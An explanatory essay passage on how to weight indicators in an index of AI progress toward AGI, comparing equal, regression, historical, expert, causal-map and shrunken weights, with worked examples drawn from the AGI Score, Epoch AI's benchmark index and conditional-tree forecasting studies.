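Claeskens and colleagues (2016), in *The Forecast Combination Puzzle: A Simple Theoretical Explanation*, add that the usual proof that fitted weights are best treats the weights as fixed. Estimated weights vary with the sample, so a forecast combined with them is not guaranteed to beat one combined with equal weights, or even the individual forecasts.

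Sources disagree on how much data regression needs. Dawes puts the threshold at 15 or 20 observations per predictor. Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, drew samples from large real and artificial datasets, fitted weights to each sample and tested them on the whole dataset. The blog post *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression"* (2018) quotes their advice to avoid regression unless errors are very small by social science standards or there are more than 100 observations per predictor. The post also calls it odd that the test data included the sample used for fitting. That overlap should have favoured regression if anything, so it does not explain why regression did badly.

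Nelson (2018), in *Simpler Isn't Better*, repeated part of the study and disagreed with it, finding that simple weights can perform quite differently when the simulations use only conditions that are plausible in social science. He would abandon regression only when researchers have strong prior knowledge of how the variables relate. So 100 observations per indicator is not a settled rule. But an AI index with three indicators and eight yearly observations has fewer than three per indicator, and even Dawes's lower threshold would require 45 years of data.

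The basic version of the historical proposal weights each indicator in proportion to its correlation with the outcome. Dana and Dawes counted such weights, along with equal weights, among the simple alternatives to regression. Their results therefore support using correlations rather than regression coefficients as weights, at least for data like theirs, but they don't show that correlations estimated from six breakthroughs would beat equal weights.

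The blog post also suggests that people with very little data use all of it for testing. An index maker with data on six breakthroughs would then fix equal weights in advance and check how the index behaved before each one. Six events make a weak test, but none of them would have been used to set the weights.

### How different two weightings really are

Estimation error matters less if the two sets of weights produce nearly the same index anyway. There is a formula for this. If every indicator is on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between indicators i and j, then two indices with weights w and v correlate at

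r = Σ wᵢvⱼρᵢⱼ / √(Σ wᵢwⱼρᵢⱼ × Σ vᵢvⱼρᵢⱼ)

where each sum runs over all pairs, including each indicator with itself. When one set of weights is equal and all n indicators correlate with one another at the same value ρ, this simplifies to

r = √{[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n] / [ρ + (1 − ρ)(w₁² + … + wₙ²)]}

In the made-up example, the squares of the historical weights (0.53, 0.33 and 0.13) add up to 0.413. The table compares the index that uses these weights with an equally weighted one.

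| Correlation among the indicators | Correlation between the two indices |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.90 |
| −0.3 | 0.75 |

Dawes gives a similar example with two uncorrelated predictors, X and Y. If one person gives X twice the weight of Y and another gives Y twice the weight of X, their totals still correlate at 0.80.

The weights therefore matter most when the indicators diverge. Over a decade in which most AI indicators rose, almost any set of positive weights would produce a similar trend. But in a single year, training compute can fall while benchmark scores rise, as may have happened in 2025, and the weights then determine whether the index goes up or down.

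A correlation of 0.99 also doesn't mean the levels are close. The index in the example stood at 67 with historical weights and 53 with equal weights. That 14-point gap matters if 100 is supposed to mean AGI, and it could persist for years while the two lines moved together.

The same r gives a rough idea of when better weights are worth estimating. Let R² be the share of the outcome's variation that the best possible weights would explain. Regression starts to beat equal weights at about

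N = (n − 1)(1 − R²) / [R²(1 − r²)]

observations. Suppose the best weights really are 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13 and would explain 30% of the variation. If the indicators are uncorrelated, the maker needs about 24 observations. If they correlate at 0.8, the maker needs about 257, because equal weights are already so nearly right. The formula is kind to regression in small samples, so the true numbers are higher.

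### Stated weights and actual influence

Indicators with equal weights can have unequal influence on an index, because those whose scores vary more move it more. If three equally weighted indicators are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 20, 10 and 5 points, the most variable one accounts for 76% of the variance in the index and the least variable for 5%. This is why Dawes calls it nonsensical to add up predictors without first putting them on a common scale.

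Putting indicators on a common scale does not ensure that their weights match their influence on the index. *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) measures an indicator's influence by the share of the index's variance that would disappear, on average, if the indicator were held fixed. When the relation between the two is linear, this share equals their squared correlation. In the several indices the paper examines, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings, stated weights were often very different from actual influence.

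An index might give equal weights to three indicators on the same scale. Suppose two of them, training compute and chip sales, correlate at 0.9, and the third, a memory test, is uncorrelated with either. Each indicator's influence, measured by its squared correlation with the index, is then 0.75 for compute and for chip sales but 0.21 for memory. Equal influence would require a weight of 0.49 for the memory test and 0.26 for each of the other two. Paruolo and colleagues found that for many real indices, no set of positive weights produces the influence that the makers say they want.

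A benchmark can also lose its influence on the index while its weight stays the same. If every leading system scores 98% on a benchmark, it adds nothing to the differences between their index scores, even if its weight is 0.53.

### The AGI Score

The AGI Score is the most prominent equally weighted index of progress toward AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues took its ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on more than a century of research on how people's scores on different tests correlate. Each ability contributes up to ten points.

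| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The reader can see which abilities produced the 30-point gain and that three did not improve at all. But people have to assess each ability by hand, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than supply an automatic test. In August 2026, a year after GPT-5 came out, the website for this index, the best-known one for AGI, still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

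The weights are also less neutral than they look, because they depend on how the abilities are divided. Memory takes up three of the ten abilities and mathematics one, so memory gets 30% of the weight and mathematics 10%. Treating memory storage and retrieval as a single ability would leave nine abilities and raise GPT-5's score from 57% to 61%. Within each ability, the weights aren't equal. In visual processing, for instance, perception counts four times as much as spatial scanning.

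The theory behind the list describes people and may not fit machines. People who are good at mathematics usually also have good working memory. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that is very rare among the people whose test results produced the ten categories.

### An average hides a zero

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets a strong ability make up for a missing one. He recommends also looking at averages that penalise imbalance, such as the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

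Geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

Scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean of 30, and a harmonic mean of 18, which penalizes the low score most. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) also uses a geometric mean to combine ten dimensions, including autonomy and economic output, into an index, so that a lopsided system can't score well.

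Fourati reports that GPT-5's score falls from 58% with the ordinary average (one point above the total in the table) to 16% with the geometric mean and 0% with the harmonic mean. His preferred measure, which averages over the whole range of means from ordinary to harmonic, gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

But the 16% is an artefact of how Fourati handles zeros. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so GPT-5's should be zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces each zero with one-millionth of a full score. On the scores in the table, that floor gives 15%, while a floor of 0.1% would give 31% and a floor of 1% would give 39%. Nothing in the data favours one floor over another, and his 24% depends on the same choice.

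A geometric mean also exaggerates the first small gain in a missing ability. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30%, a case Fourati also tests, its ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, but its true geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54%. A reader of that index would think GPT-5 had covered most of the distance to AGI in one step.

Fourati argues that his 24% is more realistic than 58% because it is closer to GPT-5's results on a hard reasoning benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, where versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because a score on an easier benchmark would have been closer to 58%.

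His objection to the ordinary average is still good, and it applies equally to historical weights, because they also add up the scores. The simplest remedy is to publish the lowest score next to the average. For GPT-5, that means an average of 57% and a lowest score of 0%, which together are more informative than 24%.

### A scale built from overlapping scores

Epoch AI's index deals with a different problem, which is that no benchmark lasts long enough to compare old models with new ones. It borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory, which lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model m has an ability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

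Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is a logistic (S-shaped) curve. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A much weaker model will score near 0% and a much stronger one near 100%.

The method can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a slope of 1. Model X scores 50% on the easy one and model Y scores 50% on the hard one, so each model's ability equals the difficulty of the benchmark it took. A third model scores 90% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. According to the curve, its ability is 2.2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1.4 units below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 3.6 units harder, and Y is 3.6 units more able than X. Real scores never fit together this neatly, so a computer looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all of them.

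A benchmark separates models best when their ability is near its difficulty. With a slope parameter of 1, the curve's gradient is 0.25 where ability equals difficulty, so a gain in ability of 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points to the score. When ability is three units above difficulty, the gradient is 0.045 and the same gain adds less than half a point, which is hard to distinguish from noise.

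The slope determines how quickly this happens. Epoch AI's example compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index's scale.

| | WeirdML, slope 0.08 | ARC-AGI, slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Gain in ability needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 points | About 13 points |

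Nobody assigns weights in this system, but each benchmark has an effective weight that depends on the model being scored. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about noise, the information in a score s is roughly proportional to α²s(1 − s), divided by the benchmark's noise variance. If ARC-AGI and WeirdML were equally noisy, ARC-AGI would count about seven times as much as WeirdML for a model at 145, 1.6 times as much at 160, and about a third as much at 170. A saturated benchmark loses its influence on the index automatically. This is an advantage over historical weights, where someone has to notice that a heavily weighted benchmark has saturated and then remove it.

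The curve doesn't fix where the scale starts or how large a unit is, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two values have no uncertainty because they define the scale, and Epoch AI publishes a 90% range for every other model. A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, where the benchmarks are informative. A rise from 150 to 160 is half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, but the index can't show how far is left to AGI because no point on the scale represents it.

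### Forecasts and false alarms

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. On the paper's original scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, the best models gained 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

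Ho and colleagues extend this line to about 4.4 units in October 2028. They convert that ability score to METR's time horizon and get 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The conversion is imprecise. Their published formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours and a model at 4.4 about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks of round-the-clock work or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. The forecast also depends on the trend and its link to the time horizon both holding far beyond any model in the data.

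They tested such a forecast on past data. A line drawn through the data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, when reasoning models arrived. They chose that date because it made forecasting hard, so the small error is encouraging, though this is only one test.

Ho and colleagues also tested how quickly they could use the index to detect that progress had sped up, for example because AI had begun to automate AI research. They generated artificial data in which progress suddenly doubled in speed, then fitted two straight lines with a break between them. They counted a speed-up as detected if the later line was at least twice as steep as the earlier one. With a realistic amount of noise, they detected the change within two to three months.

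In artificial data with no acceleration, the test raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. Even if it caught every real acceleration, its likelihood ratio would be at most 1/0.38, or 2.6. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that progress had doubled in speed should therefore raise that to at most about 40% after an alarm. Ho and colleagues recommend using the test as a prompt for further investigation. Epoch AI's shorter summary for general readers gives the two to three months but leaves out the false alarms. On the real data, the later line was 1.95 times as steep as the earlier one, just short of the threshold, with the break in April 2024.

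### One ability or several

The method assumes that a single number describes a model's ability. Ho and colleagues admit that this is false but find that it works fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, ability, difficulty and slope together explain 81% of the variation on average. The exceptions follow a pattern in which Claude models do better than their general ability predicts on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

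The choice of benchmarks also weights them implicitly. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight, without adding any questions. Their collection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning, so the general ability it measures does too. They suggest that users could give more weight to the benchmarks they consider relevant, but this would bring back the judgement that the method seemed to avoid.

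A 2026 extension of Epoch AI's index replaces the single ability with four and adds groups of people as test-takers. Most people solve abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI's almost perfectly but score close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single scale can rank people and models correctly on both kinds of test. The resulting abilities were abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks, and older question-and-answer tests. The best models ranked above every group of people on scientific knowledge but below the experts on abstract puzzles. A single score would have hidden this difference, which matters to anyone interested in human-level AI.

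The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than a single ability. But only 6% of the possible scores existed, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of abilities. The results became more consistent only after the researchers added the assumptions that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new release in a family of models tends to improve on the last. Four runs out of ten still placed the human groups differently. With so little data, the number and nature of the abilities depend partly on the researchers' assumptions.

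### What a common factor leaves open

Epoch AI's method still relies on correlation, but it correlates benchmarks with one another instead of with breakthroughs. It therefore doesn't need a list of events, but it also has no link to an outcome. Two benchmarks that correlate at 0.9 have something in common, but that may not be progress toward AGI. Even if both are equally correlated with that progress, the 0.9 only limits that correlation to between −0.97 and 0.97.

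If someone had applied the method to the best game-playing programs of the 1990s, they might have found a strong common factor behind chess, draughts and backgammon. The factor would have reflected faster computers and better search. It would have predicted results at a fourth board game quite well, but been very little use for predicting performance at translation or driving.

Something similar may be true of current benchmarks. Newer models tend to have more compute, more data and more training on problems with checkable answers, and they do better on nearly every test that can be marked automatically. That alone would produce a strong common factor. This factor may be close to what people mean by general intelligence, or closer to how much effort companies have put into what benchmarks measure.

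The best evidence that the factor predicts more than scores on its own benchmarks is its correlation with METR's time horizon, which was not used to calculate it. Ho and colleagues found that the factor explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. But METR's time horizon is also based on well-defined tasks, mostly in software, and both measures rise with a model's release date. Psychologists who found a common factor in human test results could compare it with school grades and job performance. Nobody can do the equivalent for AGI yet, but an index maker could compare the factor with outcomes outside the tests, such as the value of the paid work that AI systems complete without help.

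Like historical weights, the method misses abilities that every model lacks. If all models scored zero on a benchmark of continual learning, the result would show only that the benchmark was very hard. The AGI Score shows the missing ability as a zero in its table, because its list of abilities came from a theory of what intelligence requires and not from the scores of existing models.

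## Weights from expert judgement, causal reasoning and mixtures

Equal weights make no use of what people know about AI, and a common factor reflects only abilities that existing models already have to some degree. Someone who thinks continual learning is the main obstacle to AGI will want it to count for more than an index's fourth mathematics benchmark, even though no historical data supports this. An index maker can get such weights by asking experts for them, by working out which capabilities depend on which, or by asking forecasters how much an event would change their minds. The maker can then combine them with any weights based on historical data.

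### Asking people for the weights

CSET's Foretell project shows the simplest version. Page and colleagues chose four metrics to judge whether tension between the United States and China was rising, since nobody can measure tension directly. For each metric, they measured how far the crowd's forecast departed from the past trend, relative to the width of the trend's 95% interval.

| Metric | Departure from trend | Equal weights | Judged weights |
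|---|---|---|---|
| Falling US–China trade | 0.9 | 25% | 50% |
| Fewer O visas (for people of extraordinary ability) for Chinese applicants | 1.1 | 25% | 20% |
| Worsening public opinion of China | 0.5 | 25% | 20% |
| More Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace | 0 | 25% | 10% |
| Tension | | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The judged weights assume that trade is especially important and the incursions are not. They raise the result from 0.6 to 0.8, but tension is above its past trend with either set of weights.

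Page and colleagues decided against combining tension with four other composite measures to score three scenarios for 2025, because with so few metrics a second round of weighting would magnify the errors in the first without adding insight. For example, their "Virtually Integrated" scenario involves less tension, less defence spending on AI, more commercial investment, more skilled migration and more remote technical work. The first four measures average −0.2, so the scenario looks unlikely, as Page and colleagues concluded. But remote work alone, at 5.2, would have reversed that conclusion by raising the simple average of all five to 0.9, the highest of the three scenarios.

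Metaculus also relies on judgement for its *AGI Readiness Index*, which grew out of a workshop in November 2024. Participants had to assume that AGI would arrive in 2030 and choose three questions to ask an oracle about the world just before then. They narrowed their suggestions to eight. Hickman (2025) reports in *Announcing Indexes* that two questions tied for the most points, one about laws requiring AI companies to follow their safety policies, accept outside audits and be transparent, and the other about a public list of AI safety incidents. The index is the weighted average of the forecasts on all the questions, on a scale from −100 to 100.

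The participants also debated how closely the questions were correlated, because they wanted questions that complemented one another. Hickman says that an index's weights can come from a measure such as the value of information or can be "vibes-based". She and Metaculus invite readers to challenge the weights. Readers can disagree with these weights but can't show that they are wrong, because the participants chose what they would like to know and made no claim about what it would predict.

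Published ratings of signals may not be suitable as weights. Sarma and colleagues rate six signals of AGI timelines for robustness. Compute trends, capital investment and the shift of forecasts toward earlier dates are rated "high", the continuation of scaling laws "medium", and specific timeline predictions and economic forecasts "low". If an index maker counted these as 3, 2 and 1 points, the three high-rated signals would get 69% of the weight. But according to a note to the ratings, they assess how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts specific timelines. A signal can be very consistent but have little to do with AGI, as was the case with chess ratings. The signals' independence is also debatable, since investment pays for compute and forecasters watch both.

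### Mapping which capabilities depend on which

An expert who gives an indicator three points out of ten doesn't have to say why. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a method that starts with the reasons. They look for early warning signs of a major AI advance, which they call canaries after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. The method has three steps:

1. Experts name milestones on the way to the advance. Each one answers from their own work, so machine-learning researchers describe the limits of the methods they use, and psychologists describe human abilities that machines lack. Each limitation becomes a milestone.
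2. The experts draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B. The experts can also make it stricter, so that B is impossible without A.
3. They pick out the milestones with many outgoing arrows, and any bottleneck that is the only route to something important.

Cremer and Whittlestone try this on high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that matches an average adult on the main cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. The milestones come from interviews with 25 experts in fields including computer science and neuroscience. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves, though, and they call the map far from definitive. It has three canaries:

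- **Variable binding:** representing the parts of an input separately, so that a system can recombine them. This supports grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory, among other things.
- **Flexible memory:** storing, recognising and reusing knowledge. This supports learning from changing data, continual learning and revising old interpretations.
- **Positing unobservables:** using concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

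They don't turn the map into weights, but an index maker could do so by counting arrows. Of the dependent abilities listed above, variable binding directly supports four and flexible memory supports three. If these were the only two indicators, their weights would be 0.57 and 0.43. But flexible memory is one of the four, so variable binding also indirectly supports the three abilities that depend on memory. Including those gives seven against three, or weights of 0.70 and 0.30. If an expert deleted the arrow from variable binding to flexible memory, each would support three abilities and the weights would be equal. The weights therefore depend on the counting rule and on individual arrows, much as historical weights depend on individual breakthroughs.

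A map has the advantage of including abilities with no historical data, such as continual learning. This map shows that continual learning depends on flexible memory, which is a reason to track memory now. A list of abilities without arrows doesn't give that reason. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, present Google DeepMind's unweighted list of ten cognitive abilities that it expects general intelligence to require. They say the gap in available tests is largest for five of them, including learning and attention. Historical weights would leave these five out for lack of data, however important they are.

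Cremer and Whittlestone suggest being generous about what counts as a canary, because watching a few false ones does less harm than missing a real one. That makes sense for a watch list, but the weights in an index have to sum to 1, so every false canary takes weight away from the real ones.

### Scoring an event by how much it would change a forecast

A map shows which milestones matter but not how much. In *Conditional Trees*, written for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) quantified how much milestones matter for predicting whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as AI reducing the population to fewer than 5,000 people. The method would work just as well for AGI.

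In interviews of about an hour, they asked each expert for the probability of the final outcome. The expert then named earlier events, each at least 10% likely, that would substantially change that probability. A separate team turned these suggestions into precise questions, because experts rarely have practice at writing questions that someone can later settle. Forecasters then gave two numbers for each question: the probability of the event, P(c), and the probability of the final outcome if the event happens, p₁. Together with the current probability of the outcome, p, these fix the probability if the event doesn't happen:

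p₀ = (p − P(c) × p₁) / (1 − P(c))

The score is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove, on average:

Score = [H(p) − P(c) × H(p₁) − (1 − P(c)) × H(p₀)] / H(p)

H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question,

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is zero when the answer is certain and highest at 50%. An event scores well if it would change the forecast a lot and also has a fair chance of happening. In an invented example, a forecaster puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 30% and considers three events that could happen by the end of 2027.

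| Event | Chance of the event | Chance of AGI if it happens | Chance of AGI if it doesn't | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system keeps learning on the job for months | 30% | 60% | 17% | 14% |
| The best score on a mathematics test passes 95% | 90% | 32% | 12% | 1.6% |
| An AI system runs a large company unaided | 1% | 95% | 29% | 1.6% |

The company would be by far the most dramatic sign, but it almost certainly won't happen by then, so it scores no better than the mathematics test. Dividing each score by the total gives weights of 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09.

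These weights count some information twice if the events tend to happen together. To deal with this, McCaslin and colleagues asked forecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four of the best questions. On average, the forecasters would multiply their estimate of the risk by 10.7 if all four events happened and by 0.3 if none did. The number of combinations doubles with each added question, so ten indicators would require 1,024.

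### What the conditional-tree study found

Interviews with 21 experts and 3 superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-term forecasting questions) produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute forecasting each. McCaslin et al. used these forecasts, along with rankings by colleagues who stood in for the experts, to shorten the list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of the remaining questions, and 11 experts answered random subsets of them.

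For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions scored nine times as high on average (p = 0.025). Among those resolving later, they scored eleven times as high, but the difference was not statistically significant. The websites' users weren't trying to write questions that would be informative about extinction, so it isn't surprising that their questions scored lower. Still, the study is reasonable evidence that interviewing experts is a good way to find indicators.

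It offers much less support for using the scores as weights. After correction for multiple comparisons, no difference between individual questions was significant in either group. The top-scoring question for 2030 asked whether AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of things like bank accounts, voting or the internet. The superforecasters gave it an average score of 3.55%, but the average would be about 0.5% without one forecaster, whose score was 25%. That forecaster thought the event had a 0.5% chance of happening and would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%.

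The weights would also depend on whom the index maker asked. Experts and superforecasters both rated seven questions about 2030, including whether AI systems would be buying at least $1 million of goods and services a year on their own by then. The experts ranked that question second, and the superforecasters ranked it last. If the index maker turned the scores on the seven questions into weights, the purchasing question would get 0.22 from the experts' scores and 0.002 from the superforecasters'. The index maker's own staff could not easily stand in for the experts either. The colleagues who tried to predict the experts' views ranked the purchasing question in the bottom half, and the experts saw it only because McCaslin and colleagues had added it at random as a check.

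The study included only 8 superforecasters and 11 experts, who may not represent anyone else. Most of the experts already worried about AI, and the superforecasters were sceptical of the risk, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from that of opinion. But its results fit well with Dawes's finding about equal weights, that people are better at choosing indicators than at deciding how much each should count.

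### Whether experts add anything to the record

One objection is that experts learned what they know from the same history. Someone who gives compute a high weight today probably does so because GPT-3 and its successors needed so much of it. Expert weights might then be historical weights without the published calculation. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. If the errors of n experts all correlate at ρ, the error variance of their average, relative to that of a single expert, is

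ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

With 20 experts and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.525, slightly worse than the 0.5 that two independent experts would give. Asking another hundred people from the same community would barely lower the figure.

This objection is largely right about experts who only supply numbers. But experts also know things that a list of six breakthroughs leaves out, including the results of thousands of experiments and the design of current models. Anyone who knows that training stops before people use a model can see why the model doesn't learn from experience afterwards. An index maker can also recruit experts whose views of intelligence don't come from the recent history of AI. Cremer and Whittlestone recommend including developmental psychologists and specialists in animal cognition.

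Experts also disagree, and Sarma and colleagues say there is no empirical basis for deciding how much to trust AI researchers, who know the field, relative to superforecasters, who are skilled at forecasting. Averaging the two groups' weights hides this problem. Conditional forecasts at least show where the groups disagree. In the purchasing example, they differed modestly on how likely the event was, with the experts giving it a 54% chance and the superforecasters 35%. They differed more on what it would mean. The experts would have raised their estimate of the risk by 60% on average if it happened, while the superforecasters would not have changed theirs. The forum post *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests going further by answering another person's set of questions with one's own probabilities, to find out whether the disagreement is about the structure or only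 about the numbers.

Causal maps are most open to the objection that hardly anyone checks them. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that a wrong map could direct attention to the wrong research, and that the only way to test the method's accuracy is to use it and compare its predictions with what happens. Value-of-information scores have the same weakness, because they measure what forecasters expect to learn from an event, and even perfectly consistent forecasters can be wrong. The study's questions don't start to resolve until 2030, but Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) keeps four of them open to public forecasts, together with conditional versions, so there will be a record to check.

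The best reply is that people can prove a stated mechanism wrong before AGI arrives. Suppose experts claim that no AI system will be able to do a month-long job without a memory that lasts from one session to the next. A single system that does such jobs without one would refute the claim. With historical weights, one surprising breakthrough would only lower a correlation somewhat and change the weights slightly. Researchers can also test some mechanisms by experiment, much as in a clinical trial, by building two versions of a system that differ in one component and comparing what they can do.

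This works only if the claim is specific enough to be proved wrong. In the 2021 map, variable binding underpins grammar and mathematical reasoning. GPT-5 later got full marks on the AGI Score for mathematics and for reading and writing. Either models had acquired variable binding by then or the arrows are wrong, and nobody can tell which without an agreed test for variable binding. The map's link between flexible memory and continual learning is consistent with GPT-5's results, since it scored zero on storing new memories and couldn't learn continually. But the absence of both abilities is weak evidence that one depends on the other. To make a map that people can check, an index maker should use the stricter kind of arrow, name a test for each milestone, and write down in advance which result would remove the arrow.

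A well-tested causal arrow supports only one step of the argument that the milestone leads to AGI. The experts' view of the whole path is still a judgement.

### Moving fitted weights toward equal ones

An index maker doesn't have to choose between using the historical record and ignoring it. Past correlations are weak evidence about which indicators matter, so they justify a small departure from equal weights. Statisticians call this shrinkage. If s is the share that goes to equal weights and n is the number of indicators, then

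New weight = s × (1/n) + (1 − s) × fitted weight

In the made-up example, the historical weights for A, B and C were 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13. If the mixture is 80% equal weights and 20% historical weights, A's weight falls to 0.8 × 0.333 + 0.2 × 0.533 = 0.37. B stays at 0.33 and C rises to 0.29. The index is then 56, compared with 67 under the historical weights and 53 under equal weights.

The right share depends on how much the indicators really differ compared with how much luck makes them appear to differ. On Fisher's z scale, a correlation from N observations has a sampling variance of 1/(N − 3). If v is the variance of the indicators' true correlations on the same scale, a rough rule for the share that the fitted weights deserve is

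1 − s = v / (v + 1/(N − 3))

Suppose v is 0.05, which means that if the average true correlation is 0.5, about two-thirds of indicators have true correlations between roughly 0.3 and 0.65. With eight observations, the sampling variance is 0.2, so the fitted weights deserve 0.05/0.25, or 20%. More data would justify less adjustment:

| Independent observations | Share on equal weights | A | B | C | Index |
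|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 56 |
| 23 | 50% | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 60 |
| 83 | 20% | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 65 |

The value of 0.05 for v is a guess, and it may give the historical record too much weight. The three correlations of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 have a variance of 0.204 on the z scale. If all three indicators were equally good and their errors were independent, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.2. The data therefore contain almost no evidence that the indicators differ in quality, and an index maker who estimated v from them would put about 98% on equal weights. But three indicators are too few to estimate a variance well, and it would be strange if all indicators of AI progress were equally good. Putting 80% on equal weights is a reasonable compromise between that estimate and the expectation that indicators differ.

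The rule counts independent observations from a period when the relation was stable. When the relation between compute and progress changes, as it may have in 2024, observations from earlier years lose much of their value. The maker should then move the weights back toward equality, even though the record is longer.

Expert weights can enter the mixture in the same way. Suppose a causal map gives C (memory) a weight of 0.6 and A and B 0.2 each. An index maker might put 60% on equal weights, 20% on the historical weights and 20% on the map. No formula sets these shares, because nobody has a long enough record of how well such maps predict. It makes sense to start the map's share low and raise it as tests support its causal links.

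### Publishing the index under several weightings

Comparing the versions side by side shows a drawback of the mixture. The last column uses the earlier example in which A rises from 90 to 95 over the next year and C rises from 20 to 60.

| Weighting | A | B | C | Index now | Gain over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 67 | 8 |
| 80% equal, 20% historical | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 56 | 14 |
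| Equal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 53 | 15 |
| Causal map | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 40 | 25 |
| 60% equal, 20% historical, 20% map | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 53 | 16 |

The mixture gives almost the same result as equal weights because the historical record favours A and the map favours C, and the two nearly cancel out. The 53 alone does not show that the sources differ by 27 points. All five rows together show that AI has progressed on every weighting, but that its level and speed of progress depend heavily on which weighting is right.

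Page and colleagues similarly say that, with Foretell, they are interested only in large changes, which shouldn't depend on debatable technical choices. Publishing several weightings lets readers check whether a change depends on the choice of weights. If the index rises under all of them, people can argue about the size of the gain but not its direction. If it rises under some and falls under others, as could happen in a year when compute drops and benchmark scores climb, the index's maker shouldn't present either result as a finding about AI.

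Sarma and colleagues want influential forecasting models to undergo this kind of sensitivity analysis, in which someone varies the assumptions and reports how much the output changes. They also link each group of indicators to a specific dispute. Tests of unfamiliar reasoning problems bear on whether current methods can reach AGI at all, while the share of AI research done by AI bears on how fast progress could become. An index maker can use these links to label each weighting with the belief that would justify it, so that readers can choose a row based on their beliefs about AI rather than on which number they like.

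The maker should fix the set of weightings, and decide which one supplies the headline number, before calculating any results. Otherwise, the maker could still choose which result to publicise after seeing them all. Three to five weightings are probably enough if they represent views people actually hold. A hundred arbitrary ones would always produce a wide range, and readers would learn little from it.
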